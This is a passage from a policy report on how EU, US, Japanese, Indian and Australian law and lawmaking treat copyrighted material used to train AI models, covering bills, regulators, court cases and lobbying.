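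Opponents worry about who would bear the cost. Oscar Guinea of ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, argued in Encompass' *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy* that the largest American firms can absorb licence fees but European start-ups cannot, so strict rules would entrench the foreign companies that Europe wants to challenge. Guinea would keep Article 4 as it is. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) raises a related problem, that individual licences mostly go to the biggest owners and developers, but proposes collective payment instead. Mistral, the leading French developer, had called for a European content levy earlier in the year. A levy might suit developers because it would replace many negotiations with one charge.

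### Enforcement and the omnibus

The Article 53 duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers whose models were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

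Meanwhile, the EU had loosened parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. It postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and those for systems built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary stayed on schedule, as did the safety duties for the most advanced models. As of early December, the AI Office does not appear to have fined anyone over copyright.

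| Measure | Legal force | What a developer must do | Training outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 of the copyright directive, 2019 | Binding through national laws | Copy only what it can lawfully access, and respect opt-outs | Not covered, on the usual territorial view |
| Article 53 of the AI Act, 2024 | Binding on anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | Have a copyright policy and publish a training summary | Covered according to the preamble, but untested |
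| Copyright chapter of the Code, 2025 | Voluntary | Use crawlers that obey robots.txt, avoid known pirate sites, take complaints | Crawler promise applies anywhere |
| Parliament's resolution, 2026 | None | List every protected work or face a presumption of use | Would bar models that break EU copyright law |

### Whether any developer changed course

No frontier developer appears to have named EU copyright rules as its reason for changing a training run or keeping a model out of Europe. Companies have done both because of data protection concerns. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for about a month in 2023, and Google delayed the European launch of its chatbot Bard the same year after privacy questions from the Irish regulator. In 2024 Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts at the Irish regulator's request, and resumed its plans the following year. Meta's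 decision to hold a Llama model back from the EU, which British officials had cited, also came mainly from a dispute over personal data.

Competition law has had visible effects too. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival chatbots during an investigation, according to AFP's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). Copyright duties have led to no comparable order against a frontier developer.

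The rules may also have had a less visible effect, since a laboratory could drop reserved material from its datasets without telling anyone, and the signatories have promised that their crawlers will obey robots.txt. But OpenAI and Google gave websites a way to refuse training crawls in 2023, before the AI Act was law. Article 4 may have encouraged them, as may lawsuits and publishers' anger. The Act has made it riskier to reverse those choices and has forced some disclosure. It still lets developers train on any material they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, an arrangement British creators fought to keep out of their own law.

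## The US legislative record

The leading American laboratories train mostly in the United States, so an American rule on training data would reach them without the territorial problems that Britain and the EU faced. Since 2024, members of both parties in Congress have introduced bills to force disclosure, require consent or protect performers' voices, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. Creative groups had more success opposing legislation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a plan to keep states from enforcing their own AI laws, and creative groups were among the plan's many opponents.

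### Bills on training data and likeness

| Bill | What it would do | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, 2024 | Make developers send the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works they trained on | Expired in committee, January 2025 |
| TRAIN Act, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Let owners obtain training records by subpoena | House version sent to the Judiciary Committee, January 2026 |
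| COPIED Act, 2025 | Forbid training without consent on works that carry a digital label of origin | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, 2025 | Let people sue over training on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent | Introduced in the Senate |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, 2026 | Make developers liable for training on copyrighted work | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
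| CREATOR Act, 2026 | Protect visual artists against commercial AI imitations of their style | Introduced in the House, June 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act, 2026 version | Create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness | On the Senate's calendar since 24 June 2026 |

Adam Schiff, then a California congressman, introduced the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act in April 2024. It would have required developers to file a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data at least 30 days before releasing a model, and to file summaries for models already on the market. The minimum fine of $5,000 was small for a frontier developer, but the summaries could have given copyright owners the evidence they needed to sue.

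The U.S. Senate's *TRAIN Act* (2025) takes a narrower approach and would let copyright owners find out which of their own works a developer had used. An owner would file a proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration with the clerk of a federal district court. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena, and the developer would have to hand over copies of the works or records identifying them, according to PolicySoup's *TRAIN Act*. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work. The bill avoids the main objection to Kidron's amendments in the House of Lords, because no developer would have to publish a list of everything it used.

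SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild endorsed the TRAIN Act, as Giella reported in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (2026). The 2024 version never came to a vote, according to PYMNTS, and four senators from both parties reintroduced the bill in July 2025. It first reached the House in January 2026.

Other proposals would go beyond disclosure and require consent. At a Senate hearing in July 2025, the attorney Maxwell Pritt accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of the "largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in our nation's history". A few days later Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act with a Democratic colleague. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, went furthest. The draft her office published has a section on AI training and fair use, and the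 law firm Alston & Bird listed copyright among the draft's main differences from White House policy.

The NO FAKES Act has advanced further than any of these. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, as McDermott reported in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a property right in their voice and visual likeness. They could license the right for up to ten years at a time, and the right could last up to 70 years after death. The bill would allow lawsuits against anyone who knowingly published an unauthorised digital replica, and against companies offering products whose main purpose is to make replicas of particular people without permission. It includes exceptions for news, documentaries and parody.

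The bill would pose little legal risk to the maker of a general-purpose model, because it shields companies from liability for replicas that other people make with their products, unless the product is mainly for making replicas. The right also covers what people publish, not what developers copy for training. These limits probably explain the bill's broad support. The Recording Academy lists OpenAI, IBM and YouTube among the backers, along with the record labels and SAG-AFTRA. The White House also favours a federal right of this kind.

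The CREATOR Act also targets outputs. Copyright does not protect an artist's style, and the bill would fill that gap for visual artists, according to Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft* (2026). A developer could presumably train on an artist's pictures and still comply by blocking imitations.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Technology companies wanted a single national approach. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told senators that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of regulation.

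The Human Artistry Campaign wrote to the Senate's leaders the next day, with signatures from more than 30 groups of musicians, actors, writers and their representatives. The campaign objected in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) that the clause would wipe out state protections against deepfakes without offering federal ones. It also wanted to keep state laws that make developers disclose their training material, such as California's 2024 law, because without them creators would struggle to prove that anyone had copied their work. Songwriters of North America (2025) told senators that state law had been the only accessible way for many of its members to fight back.

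Senate rules let a budget bill pass by a simple majority, but they exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban on state AI regulation a condition of federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. That gave states another reason to object. Campaigners warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of both a $42 billion broadband programme and the $500 million set aside for AI, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025).

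In March 2024 Tennessee's governor signed the ELVIS Act, which protects people from unauthorised AI copies of their voice. Nashville's country music industry had championed the law. Blackburn, who represents Tennessee, sponsors the NO FAKES Act, which she regards as the federal equivalent. On 18 June 2025 she and Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in a press conference against the moratorium. Blackburn said the moratorium would prevent Tennessee from implementing the ELVIS Act (Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium*, 2025). Skrmetti worried more broadly that companies would use it to resist any consumer protection case involving a product with an AI component.

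Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Blackburn, announced on 30 June, that cut the period to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, pointed out that a law written to restrain AI necessarily burdens it, so the ELVIS Act might not have qualified for the exemption meant to protect it.

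Blackburn abandoned the deal that evening. In a statement quoted by Hendrix in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (2025), she said the text could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Cantwell proposed striking the whole provision, and the Senate agreed shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Cruz voted with them, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider bill, voted against.

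### Who defeated it

The compromise is the best evidence that the music industry mattered. Cruz wrote protection for artists into a national bill to win over one senator, Blackburn, so he evidently believed she needed it. He said afterwards that the deal could have "passed easily" if she had stayed with it (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, 2025). The RIAA (2025) thanked Blackburn and Cantwell for protecting artists and rights holders.

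Cruz had an interest in blaming Blackburn and outsiders, including China and California's Democratic governor, rather than admitting that his plan was unpopular in his own party. He withdrew the compromise before senators could vote on it. The margin of the later vote is also weak evidence, because by then the moratorium was lost and even Cruz had stopped defending it.

State officials had been organising against the moratorium for weeks. Seventeen Republican governors and 37 state attorneys general spoke out against it, according to *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Some 260 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, signed a letter opposing it, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Republican senators could dismiss complaints from Hollywood more easily than complaints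 from their own governors.

Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) attributes the ban's defeat mainly to conservatives who distrust large technology companies. The activist Mike Davis attacked the plan as "AI amnesty" on Steve Bannon's show and texted Donald Trump urging him to stay neutral. One of Bannon's associates claimed that the show had persuaded Blackburn to drop the deal, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*. Blackburn's phrase "kids, creators, and conservatives" fits this explanation as well as it fits the one that credits the music industry.

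Child-safety groups had the argument with the broadest appeal. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her son's death, and other bereaved parents wrote to lawmakers. Safety advocates did much of the organising. Encode AI (2025), a youth-led group that also campaigns on catastrophic risks, and the children's charity Common Sense Media led a letter from more than 140 organisations. The letter was about accountability and harm to families rather than loss of control over advanced AI.

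The music industry probably drew Blackburn into the fight over the moratorium early and made the compromise hard to draft. It is much less likely that the industry's opposition would have been enough to defeat the moratorium without the governors, attorneys general and parents. The exemption Cruz offered was partly for artists, and it still failed. The creative groups also helped protect laws they had never asked for, including the safety law for frontier models that California passed that September. Under the moratorium, the state could not have enforced that law without risking federal money.

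### Preemption after the moratorium

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, returned within months, when Republican leaders tried to add it to the annual defence bill in late 2025. Demand Progress' *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (2025) describes a coalition of more than 250 organisations that opposed the attempt. Congress left preemption out of the bill.

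Trump then acted without Congress. Under his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), the Justice Department set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and states with "onerous" laws were to lose some broadband funding. The order also called for a national framework under which "copyrights are respected". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noticed that those words were missing from a leaked draft. They may have been added as a concession to the creative groups, but they did not protect any state law. The order told officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centres or the government's own use of AI, and did not mention creators among these exceptions.

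The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its legislative plan of March 2026, treated creators in much the same way. It gave them their own section. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also counted them among his "5 Cs", along with children, communities, censorship and competitiveness, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). But the plan's exemptions from preemption again left creators out, except where a general law on fraud or consumer protection helped them. The administration also wanted to bar states from regulating AI development. This would probably have overridden California's law requiring developers to disclose their training data, since that law appears to regulate development.

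The House has since moved towards a narrower bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators opposed the draft, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and others collected thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*.

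On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The last action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* is the bill's referral to two House committees that day. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place generally applicable laws, rules for people who use or deploy AI, and protections for minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which should help her proposal.

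The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for creators, but they have little need for one because the bill's preemption falls almost entirely on state safety laws. The ELVIS Act is not about risk reporting, and neither is a training-data disclosure law, unless a court reads "risk transparency" very broadly. The creative groups' state laws are now less exposed to preemption than the safety advocates', although Trahan's change would protect strong safety laws as well.

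### The executive branch and fair use

In March 2025, while the White House was gathering views for an AI action plan, OpenAI and Google asked it to defend training on copyrighted work as fair use. OpenAI cited national security, arguing that the United States would lose the AI race if Chinese developers could use data that American developers could not. Google wanted fair use and text and data mining exceptions so that developers could avoid long and unpredictable negotiations with copyright owners. More than 400 actors, film-makers and musicians wrote to the White House to object.

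The Copyright Office took a position between the two sides in its report on training, released as a pre-publication version on 9 May 2025. It rejected the argument that training is always fair use because it resembles human learning, and concluded that fair use depends on what a developer copied, from where and for what purpose. It said that training a model for research or analysis would be more likely to qualify, but that copying vast numbers of works to generate material that competes with them, especially when the copies came from pirate sites, would exceed the established limits of fair use.

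The most contentious part of the report was about market harm. Courts usually ask whether a copy takes sales from the original. The Office thought they should also consider market dilution, the theory that AI output can harm authors by flooding the market, even when it copies no particular work. It acknowledged that this theory was new. It advised the government to let voluntary licensing develop without intervening for the time being.

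The Copyright Office's report is not binding, though judges may find it persuasive. Two weeks after its release, the Human Artistry Campaign told senators that the report had confirmed that "many forms of this conduct" are illegal. This overstated the report's conclusions, since the Office had declined to judge any particular developer.

Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, the day before the report came out. The day after it came out, the White House told Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, that she was dismissed too. Joe Morelle, a senior House Democrat, attributed her dismissal to the report. The timing suggests a link, but the administration was removing many other officials in the same period. Perlmutter sued, arguing that the president had no power to remove her, and an appeals court reinstated her in September 2025 while the case continued.

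The AI action plan of July 2025 did not address copyright. Trump said at its launch that developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model had learned from. In its more careful March 2026 framework, the White House wrote that it believes training on copyrighted material is lawful but that the courts should decide, and it asked Congress not to interfere. It also suggested legislation letting copyright owners negotiate payment collectively without breaking antitrust law, as long as the legislation did not settle when a licence is necessary. In September 2026 the Justice Department filed a court brief supporting OpenAI.

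Neither side therefore got a statute. The White House agrees with OpenAI and Google about fair use but has advised against writing that position into law. That advice also counts against more ambitious bills related to the TRAIN Act.

### What laboratories can have felt

None of these bills has obliged a laboratory to license, remove or disclose anything. Congressional records show which bills stalled and who won exemptions, but they would not show whether a laboratory dropped a dataset because it feared a future law. Evidence of any such effect has to come from other sources.

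OpenAI backs the creative groups on voice and likeness, where the NO FAKES Act would cost it little. It asked the government for help on training, where a rule requiring permission to use copyrighted work could cost it a great deal. This suggests that OpenAI saw copyright liability as a serious risk, although companies also lobby against costs they could easily bear. Because Congress has not legislated on training, the risk depends on judges, who can award damages for past copying.

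## The legislative records of Japan, India and Australia

Unlike Congress, Japan's legislature has settled much of the question of whether training on copyrighted work is lawful, mostly in developers' favour. It did so in 2018, years before ChatGPT. An Indian government committee has proposed letting developers train on any copyrighted work but requiring them to pay for it. Australia's government ruled out an exception for training in October 2025, but within a year it was consulting on something close to an exception.

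### Japan's broad permission

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act took effect in January 2019 and replaced a narrower exception for computer analysis. It lets anyone use a work, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. Extracting word patterns from a million novels does not count as enjoyment in the way that reading one does, and the article lists data analysis as a permitted use. The exception covers commercial developers, who do not have to pay copyright owners, and owners have no right to opt out.

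The permission ends where the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature or purpose of the work and the way it is used. The statute does not define unreasonable prejudice. In March 2024 a panel at Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government body responsible for copyright, published an interpretation after receiving about 25,000 comments on a draft. The interpretation does not bind the courts, but developers and owners have little other guidance.

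The panel thought that Article 30-4 does not apply if one of a developer's purposes is to make a model reproduce the creative expression in its training works, even if the developer also has another purpose. This could happen when a developer gives a model extra training on a small set of works to copy what is distinctive in them. Ordinary training on a huge mixed collection usually has no such purpose.

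The panel was cautious about what counts as unreasonable prejudice. Its clearest example was copying a database that the owner sells for data analysis. It thought the same could be true of a developer that bypasses a technical block, such as robots.txt, on a site whose owner evidently plans to sell the contents as a database. A publisher that blocks crawlers and also offers its archive to AI companies therefore has a better claim than one that only blocks them, which amounts to a partial opt-out for owners who sell or plan to sell their content as data. An illustrator has a much weaker claim, because the panel did not think a flood of competing pictures in a similar style was enough by itself. It therefore rejected something close to the market dilution theory that the US Copyright Office endorsed a year later.

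Newspapers and the anime industry have pressed hardest for tighter rules. In August 2025 the Yomiuri Shimbun, Japan's largest newspaper, sued the AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo for about ¥2.2 billion, alleging that it had taken roughly 120,000 articles in five months. Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun sued later that month and accused Perplexity of ignoring robots.txt. These cases mainly concern retrieval rather than training. The panel had already doubted that Article 30-4 covers retrieval when the aim is to show users what a news article expresses. The newspapers could therefore win without making it unlawful to train a model on their archives.

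The protest over Sora 2 dealt more directly with training. OpenAI released this video generator on 30 September 2025, and users were soon making clips that resembled well-known anime and game characters. In late October the Content Overseas Distribution Association, an anti-piracy body whose members include Studio Ghibli and Bandai Namco, asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' work without permission. It argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, and that a company without it is not excused by stopping when asked. Article 30-4 is an obstacle to that argument, but the association said that copying during training may infringe where, as with Sora 2, the outputs closely resemble particular works.

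OpenAI made a concession, but the association had little to do with it. Sam Altman promised copyright owners more control over their characters on 3 October, more than three weeks before the association's letter, and Hollywood was also complaining. The promise covered what users could generate, so OpenAI could keep it without retraining its models.

As of early December 2026, Japan does not appear to have amended Article 30-4. The government has preferred voluntary measures, and around the turn of the year it consulted on a code under which developers would publish an outline of their training data or explain why they had not. Japanese creators have therefore won less from their legislature than British or European ones, and their best prospects are claims about outputs and retrieval.

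### India's compulsory licence

Indian copyright law has no text and data mining exception. In December 2025 a committee led by the industry ministry's department for industrial promotion and internal trade published a working paper that proposed a mandatory blanket licence, under which developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed and owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a royalty once they earned money from their systems. A single body formed by rights holders' organisations would collect and distribute the royalties, and a government-appointed committee would set the rate.

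The paper set no rate, but suppose it were 1 percent and a developer's models earned $20 billion a year worldwide, including $400 million from Indian customers.

| Who pays, and on what | Calculation | Royalty per year |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer, on worldwide revenue | 1% of $20 billion | $200 million |
| Large developer, on Indian revenue only | 1% of $400 million | $4 million |
| Start-up with $2 million in revenue | 1% of $2 million | $20,000 |
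| Laboratory with no revenue yet | 1% of nothing | Nothing |

The choice of royalty base changes the large developer's bill fiftyfold, which probably matters more than any likely negotiation over the rate. The committee favoured worldwide revenue. Under either base, the developer would pay the same whether it trained on a thousand books or a million, so the royalty gives it no reason to use less data. Such a scheme would raise the cost of frontier models without restricting lawful access to data, and would probably widen that access.

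Nasscom, India's main technology industry association, was represented on the committee and dissented. It wanted an exception with an opt-out and compared compulsory royalties to a tax on innovation. By February 2026 it was making a different argument, that India had not measured the market for training licences and that legislation risked "displacing commercial arrangements that are quietly working". The Digital Creators Coalition later quoted this argument with approval to Australia's prime minister. Publishers and software companies seldom agree about copyright, but many on both sides would rather negotiate than let a government committee set the price.

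The proposal has since stalled. The committee had promised a second paper within about two months but had not prepared one by 4 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### ANI v OpenAI

Meanwhile, a judge had considered the question the committee left open, whether existing law already allows training. Asian News International (ANI), a news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024 over the use of its articles to train and run ChatGPT. ANI asked for an interim injunction to stop OpenAI from storing or using its material until the trial. Justice Amit Bansal refused the injunction on 24 July 2026. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, called his ruling the first Indian decision to consider whether training a large language model infringes copyright.

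The judge held that, at this stage of the case, OpenAI's stored copies of ANI's published news did not appear to infringe copyright (Prasad 2026, *OpenAI's Act Of Storing ANI's Works Does Not Amount To Copyright Infringement*). He placed OpenAI's training within the fair dealing defence in section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act, which covers private or personal use, including research.

According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, he also thought developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from multiple sources. He expected an injunction to hurt models being developed in India in particular, as well as the millions of Indians who use ChatGPT, many without paying.

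The judge and the government's committee started from much the same premise, that a developer can't negotiate with every copyright owner. The committee concluded that developers should have a single licence and pay for it. The judge's reading of the present law lets OpenAI train without paying, at least until trial. But he was ruling on an interim application, without full evidence on what licences cost, and he did not rule out that developers could need a licence.

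ANI appealed, and in September two judges of the same court told OpenAI to respond and set another hearing for 5 December, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). ANI argues that the judge in effect imported American fair use into a statute that lists specific exceptions. It says a clause about private or personal use can't cover commercial copying on this scale. That argument seems strong on the wording of the Act, although the word "research" gives OpenAI some basis for a reply. If ANI wins, the case for the compulsory licence will look stronger, because developers in India would otherwise need permission from each copyright owner.

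### Australia's refusal and second thoughts

Australia has no exception that covers commercial training. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent advisory body, raised the possibility of a text and data mining exception, and some technology companies lobbied for one. Musicians told a Senate committee in October that an opt-out would leave individual artists facing companies worth billions. Later that month Michelle Rowland, the attorney-general, ruled the exception out. Her reason, given in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, was that it would let developers train on Australian work "for free and without permission".

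Australia's Productivity Commission found no current case for overhauling copyright law to help AI in its final report in December, according to The Music's *ARIA Welcome Productivity Commission's Data Mining Findings*. In April 2026 the government repeated that it was not considering a copyright exception (Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026)).

The government did, however, consult on licensing. *Copyright and AI* (Milicevic and Giles, 2025) describes three options, and the table also includes the two proposals that leaked in September 2026.

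| Proposal | How a developer gets permission | How an owner can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licences, 2025 | Negotiates with owners or with bodies that represent them | By declining the deal |
| Statutory licence, 2025 | The law grants it in return for payment | Cannot refuse |
| Extended collective licence, 2025 | A collecting society's licence also covers owners who are not members | Usually by opting out |
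| Leaked proposal based on deals, 2026 | Signs enough deals with rights companies, then may train on any unprotected Australian material | By "digitally protecting" the work |
| Leaked proposal based on collecting societies, 2026 | Signs with industry bodies, whose licences also cover non-members | By "digitally protecting" the work |

The technology trade body AIIA (2025) supported voluntary licences and opposed the other two options, which it thought would disrupt a developing market and deter investment. Screenrights (2025), a collecting society for film and television, also opposed a statutory licence and saw no widespread market failure. But it worried that honest developers might be unable to license smaller owners' work even when the owners were willing to sell, and that dishonest developers might keep copying it because those owners can't afford to sue.

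In mid-2026 Anthropic was pressing for a legal way to train its models in Australia before its stock market listing (So, *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*, 2026). It was reportedly offering a pool of money for content if the government set up a simple system for blanket deals with owners (AdNews, *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement*, 2026). Its readiness to pay suggests that the price of Australian content was a smaller obstacle than having to negotiate with many owners separately.

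At the same time, APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, led a delegation of creative groups to Parliament at the start of July with an open letter that had more than 7,000 signatures (AdNews, *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech's copyright violations*, 2026). In a speech on 15 July, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, seemed to side with them, saying that no company should train AI on Australian work unless the artist has control, including over the price, and that anything less was theft. Annabelle Herd, who runs the record labels' association ARIA, took the speech as a signal to AI companies to start licensing (Jenke, *Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation*, 2026).

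In the same package of announcements, however, the government aimed to "unlock AI training in Australia" and attract investment without weakening owners' rights, according to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, called the dispute between developers and owners a stalemate that needed government leadership.

Two months later David Pocock, an independent senator, tabled confidential consultation documents titled "AI on Australian Terms", which contained the two leaked proposals. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that they listed compensation, control, and certainty for all sides among their principles. Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal spokeswoman, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". Ministers replied that they were still consulting and wanted creators to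 have both control and compensation. Unlike an ordinary exception, the proposals would have required developers to strike some deals, but developers could have used the work of artists outside those deals without permission unless the artists opted out.

*Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia*, published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank's website, The Strategist, is Australia's best-known argument for this approach. It proposed a permit to train and a separate fund for creators, so that creators could be paid without anyone first working out which works were in a dataset. It argued that no existing licence, or combination of licences, would be enough for training in Australia. APRA AMCOS objected that developers had hardly tried to obtain licences, stating in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry that no major AI platform had asked to license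 copyright material in Australia in four years.

Foreign creative groups soon joined in. On 19 October some 60 organisations, mostly from outside Australia, told Albanese in a letter published by the News/Media Alliance (2026) that the plans were an exception "in all but name" and warned that Australia could become a place to "launder infringement worldwide". The UK's Creators' Rights Alliance, whose side had just defeated an opt-out at home, raised the same concern in *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026). Because the copyright law that applies is that of the country where the copying happens, a developer could bring British books to Australia and train on them there.

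The letters also relied on trade law. The Digital Creators Coalition argued that a fund for Australian creators alone would break the Australia–United States free trade agreement, which requires equal treatment of each country's nationals. A fund open to everyone whose work went into a model would avoid this problem but pay each of them very little. The coalition's prediction that models trained in Australia would be shut out of Europe and the United States was less convincing, because neither has a settled rule that would do this and the European Parliament's request for one has no legal force.

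The campaign's supporters included Rod Sims, a former head of the competition regulator, whose authority did not depend on owning copyrights. He helped design the 2021 code that pushed Google and Facebook to pay Australian news publishers. According to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026), he warned that the country could become a copyright "tax haven" for AI companies. He wanted the companies to negotiate or go to court, and he expected a constitutional challenge to the reforms (Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026)). The challenge would presumably rest on the constitution's requirement that the federal government acquire property on just terms.

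In late November a joint parliamentary committee on AI published more than 40 recommendations, including copyright payments (Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). The opposition parties, which had attacked the leaked plan in September, supported a copyright change (Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash*, 2026). The music industry still opposed any new scheme, but it could welcome the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work (APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*). Payment and control are harder to reconcile when an owner refuses permission, and the legislation will have to say what happens then. A large law firm is also gauging claimants' interest in a class action (Bansal, 2026, *AI is learning from creators' work*). Draft legislation is due in early 2027.

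The Australian creative groups have so far kept the exception out of law, and their campaign is the most likely reason that ministers have twice promised not to adopt it. But they have not persuaded the government to leave the law unchanged.

### Whether permissive rules attract training

Japan's copyright exception is clearer than American fair use and has been in force since 2019, but no leading laboratory is known to train its frontier models in Japan. This suggests that copyright does not strongly influence where companies train these models. Japanese companies such as NTT, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI build models, but none of them competes with the best American or Chinese systems. Indian companies are also training models, without any exception written for the purpose.

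The law is less clear in the countries that do host frontier training. American developers rely on a defence that the courts are still working out, and China has no general text and data mining exception. Countries evidently don't need a clear permission to attract frontier training, and Japan's experience suggests that having one isn't enough. This counts against the law firm Ashurst's view that training is concentrated overseas, particularly in the United States, because other countries offer exceptions that Australia lacks.

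Comparing the three countries gives only weak evidence of how their laws affect AI development. Three countries are a small sample, and they differ in almost everything else that matters to a laboratory, including electricity prices, access to chips, capital and the number of experienced researchers. The leading American companies were already established at home when Japan changed its law. Companies also rarely publish where they train their models, so nobody can compare the countries by individual training run.

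Permissive rules may be a response to the lack of an AI industry. Japan loosened its law partly to encourage one, and Australian ministers reconsidered theirs while OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing investment. Governments with little AI development have more reason to offer permissive rules, so a simple comparison between countries could make such rules look useless even if they helped a little. Without its exception, Japan might have even less AI training.

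A company's decision about whether to train at a particular site would be better evidence, and the closest example is from Australia. In September 2026 Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, reportedly told the newspaper *The Australian* that the company wasn't ready to discuss local training while copyright barriers remained. OpenAI was bargaining for a change in the law, so it had a reason to overstate the barrier. Dean Ormston, chief executive of APRA AMCOS, replied to the companies: "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

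Anthropic's plans are stronger evidence because they involve money. The company has agreed to lease part of a proposed A$32 billion data centre hub in Queensland, and under current law it is expected to run its Claude models there but not train them. Copyright law seems to have affected how Anthropic will use the site without preventing the investment. The effect on Anthropic's total training is probably small, since the company can serve users from Queensland and keep its American chips free for training.

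## Court rulings and settlements

Congress has not passed a statute, so judges are deciding whether American developers need permission to copy. In the two best-known rulings on large language models, both from June 2025, the developers won on training. A small legal search company lost its case, and an appeals court upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Anthropic made the largest payment so far, $1.5 billion, because it had downloaded millions of pirated books, although it had won on training.

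### How the four factors apply to training

The first fair use factor is the purpose and character of the use. Courts mainly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Developers argue that they copy novels to extract patterns of language, not to give people copies to read. Copyright owners answer that the resulting models can also generate novels. Commercial use counts against a defendant, but less so when the use is highly transformative.

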